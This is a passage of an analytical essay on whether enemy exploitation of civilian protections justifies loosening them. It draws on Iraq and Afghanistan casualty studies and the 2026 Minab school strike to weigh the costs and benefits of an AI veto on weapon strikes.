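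Other wars may not follow the same pattern. Condra and Shapiro cite a 2009 study of Chechnya in which random artillery fire on villages reduced later insurgent activity. Condra and Shapiro measured attacks only in the weeks after civilian deaths, so they cannot rule out that a harsh campaign shortens a war. Iraqis may also have been more forgiving when they knew that insurgents had put the victims in danger, but Condra and Shapiro did not separate the deaths of human shields from other deaths.

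### What restraint was worth in Afghanistan

Felter and Shapiro applied similar reasoning to "courageous restraint", the idea that troops in Afghanistan should accept more risk to avoid harming civilians. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Changing Rules of War* summarizes their argument that local people's support and information are key to success in asymmetric conflicts.

At an earlier talk in Washington, reported by RFE/RL, Shapiro said that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one less attack in an average-sized Afghan district over the next six weeks. In Helmand province, he said, avoiding ten average-sized incidents meant six fewer attacks on American personnel and one less American casualty.

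The Helmand figures support restraint, but they also show that it may do little to protect the troops who hold fire. If holding fire in those ten incidents led to two American casualties, it would have caused one more American casualty than it prevented. The case for restraint would then depend on the value of the Afghans' lives and any longer-term benefit from their support.

### Whether these results apply to wars between states

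The Coalition in Iraq had far more firepower than the insurgents and struggled mainly to find them. Condra and Shapiro warn that the results might be very different where insurgents lack fighters rather than hiding places. A war between states differs even more from Iraq, because an army can see a tank brigade from the air without a tip from a villager. Angering villagers may therefore harm the army less. Condra and Shapiro's finding would be more relevant once the army occupied the enemy's towns and had to look for fighters among the residents.

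Advocates of looser rules can also argue that winning a large war quickly saves civilians. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) finds this reasoning in the campaign against Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held Mosul in Iraq and Raqqa in Syria. In March 2017 General Townsend, an American commander, said the best way to end the suffering was to "win in Mosul and win in Raqqa and do it fast."

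The argument is reasonable when the enemy is killing the people it controls, since more of them die with each week of delay. But it holds only if looser rules shorten the fighting enough to offset the additional deaths they cause. *The Human Factor* (2022) describes the loss of civilian life in that campaign as devastating, with widespread displacement and disruption to health care and schools. War on the Rocks, replying to critics of restraint, points out that looser rules kill more people when armies fight in crowded cities.

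The studies of Iraq and Afghanistan therefore weaken the case for loosening protections in a counterinsurgency, but they provide little evidence about a war between large armies. An advocate of loosening protections in such a war would need separate evidence that doing so saves more lives than it takes.

### Minab and the cost of a missing veto

When an enemy exploits a weapon's veto on firing, the weapon spares people who are lawful targets, but without the veto it can kill people who are not, even if no one has tried to deceive the attacker.

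On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and its grounds. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a Drop Site News count of at least 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Others have reported a higher toll of at least 165 schoolgirls.

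In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission judged that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there and had not adequately verified it. It considered this failure reckless rather than negligent, because the Americans were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

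The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. It reached this conclusion although the United States had not answered its questions, as it acknowledged in a passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). The article disputes the mission's legal reasoning, but its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

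The Pentagon has not published its own investigation. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to keep it back until after the American elections at the earliest. The available account comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They described a series of smaller failures that nobody caught:

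- Satellite images showed walls separating the school from a neighbouring military base by 2017, and a football pitch and painted playground markings by 2018.
- One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database.
- Planners prepared more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours, and software condensed work that had once taken hours into minutes.
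- Some staff expected that software, Palantir's Maven, to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.
- None of the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists reviewed the site, though the officials could not say whether a review would have been enough.

A system in the missile that could veto the strike might have prevented it, but only with information that the planners lacked. Galliott and Scholz suggest programming the locations of schools into weapons. If someone had compiled those locations from recent satellite images, MinAI would have identified the planners' supposed military facility as a school and aborted the strike. A camera searching for red crosses or people with raised hands would probably have found nothing, because the children were indoors.

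Wrongly holding fire is also easier to correct than wrongly striking. Suppose a strict veto had blocked 50 of the 1,000 strikes on that first day, some because of tricks and some because of ordinary mistakes. Planners could have reviewed the 50 targets and attacked many of them later, but nobody could have undone the strike on the school. Delay would still have hurt the campaign, since the Pentagon wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and a spared missile launcher might have fired in the meantime.

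The Minab strike shows how much harm a single unchecked error can do, but one strike does not show how often such errors happen, so it cannot prove that missing vetoes kill more people than exploited ones. Anyone who wants to loosen a veto because enemies exploit it has to count the errors the veto would have caught, including those the enemy did nothing to cause.

### Whether the exploiter takes the blame

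People who blame the side that exploits civilian protections have a reasonable starting point. If a robber drives off with a hostage and the hostage dies in the police chase, most of us blame the robber first. If an attacker had to accept all the blame for the deaths of human shields, the enemy would benefit from its own crime.

Police who ram a robber's car knowing that a hostage is inside would still have to justify it. The robber's crime gives them a reason to arrest him, and perhaps to shoot him, but the hostage has done nothing to lose her claim to their care. Neither have people forced to act as shields. Their captor deserves punishment for endangering them, but his guilt is no reason to care less about their deaths.

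Voluntary human shields have a weaker complaint if they are killed, because they chose the risk and could have left. This may not be true of a student who joins a protest on a bridge, since she may not understand the danger or may be unable to leave once the crowd closes in behind her. Where the complaint is weaker, that could justify asking soldiers to take less risk for the volunteers' sake, but it does not follow that the attacker may ignore them.

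A fighter disguised as a civilian has no grounds for complaint if the weapon identifies him, because he was always a lawful target. Real civilians do have grounds for complaint if they are killed because the army stopped trusting civilian clothes. The fighter shares the blame for those deaths because he made the army suspicious, but the army is still responsible for deciding to shoot at people it could no longer identify.

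A soldier with seconds to choose can more easily say that the enemy left no alternative than a programmer who sets a weapon to ignore hostages can. The programmer decides months in advance, with time to consider slower weapons, closer inspection or an exception for troops in danger.

In Iraq, blaming the enemy would have done little on average to help the Coalition. If Condra and Shapiro are right about informing, Iraqis withheld information from whichever side had killed civilians. This evidence doesn't settle who deserved the blame, but how people reacted matters to a commander who hopes the public will hold the exploiter responsible.

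An accusation of shielding may also be wrong. After the Minab strike, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who said that the school was for children of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and that its location showed how Iran uses "civilian shields". But a navy may put a school beside its base because the parents work there. The accusation needs evidence that someone chose the site to deter attack, and if no one did, only the attacker is to blame. The United Nations mission found no military use of the building.

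### Galliott and Scholz's "undiminished" case

Galliott and Scholz think exploitation should not change the case for a veto. They conclude that even without international protections against countermeasures, "the moral imperative for MinAI in weapons remains undiminished". They argue this partly because fielding countermeasures is itself "antihumanitarian" and potentially illegal, though they accept that many forces will do it anyway.

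MinAI can only cancel strikes that people have ordered, so when an opponent fools it, the weapon spares a target rather than killing someone it should have spared. Without MinAI, the same weapon would hit a hospital if its planners targeted one by mistake. MinAI may therefore be much better than no veto, even if opponents can sometimes fool it.

But "undiminished" is too strong, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one of 1,000 strikes would hit a school by mistake and kill 150 people, and that the veto has an even chance of preventing it. With no tricks, the veto saves 75 lives on average. Suppose also that each time an opponent tricks it, the spared target goes on to kill one person on average. With 50 tricks, the veto saves a net 25 lives, and with 100 it leads to 25 more deaths than it prevents.

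Countermeasures therefore weaken the case for the veto, and enough of them could defeat it. Galliott and Scholz could have defended the narrower claim that the veto remains worth having at any realistic level of abuse, but they would have needed to estimate that level.

The example may also overstate how much harm a veto prevents, because planners who trust the veto might check their targets less carefully. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence, and it did not. A commander who thinks the missile will recognise a school has a similar excuse to skip the final check of satellite pictures. If the veto then misses the school, its presence will have helped cause the strike.

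The balance will differ from one weapon to another. A veto suits a cruise missile aimed at a fixed building, because planners can investigate a suspicious red cross and order another strike the next day. It is riskier for a weapon defending a gate, because the guards would not get a second chance to stop an attacker.
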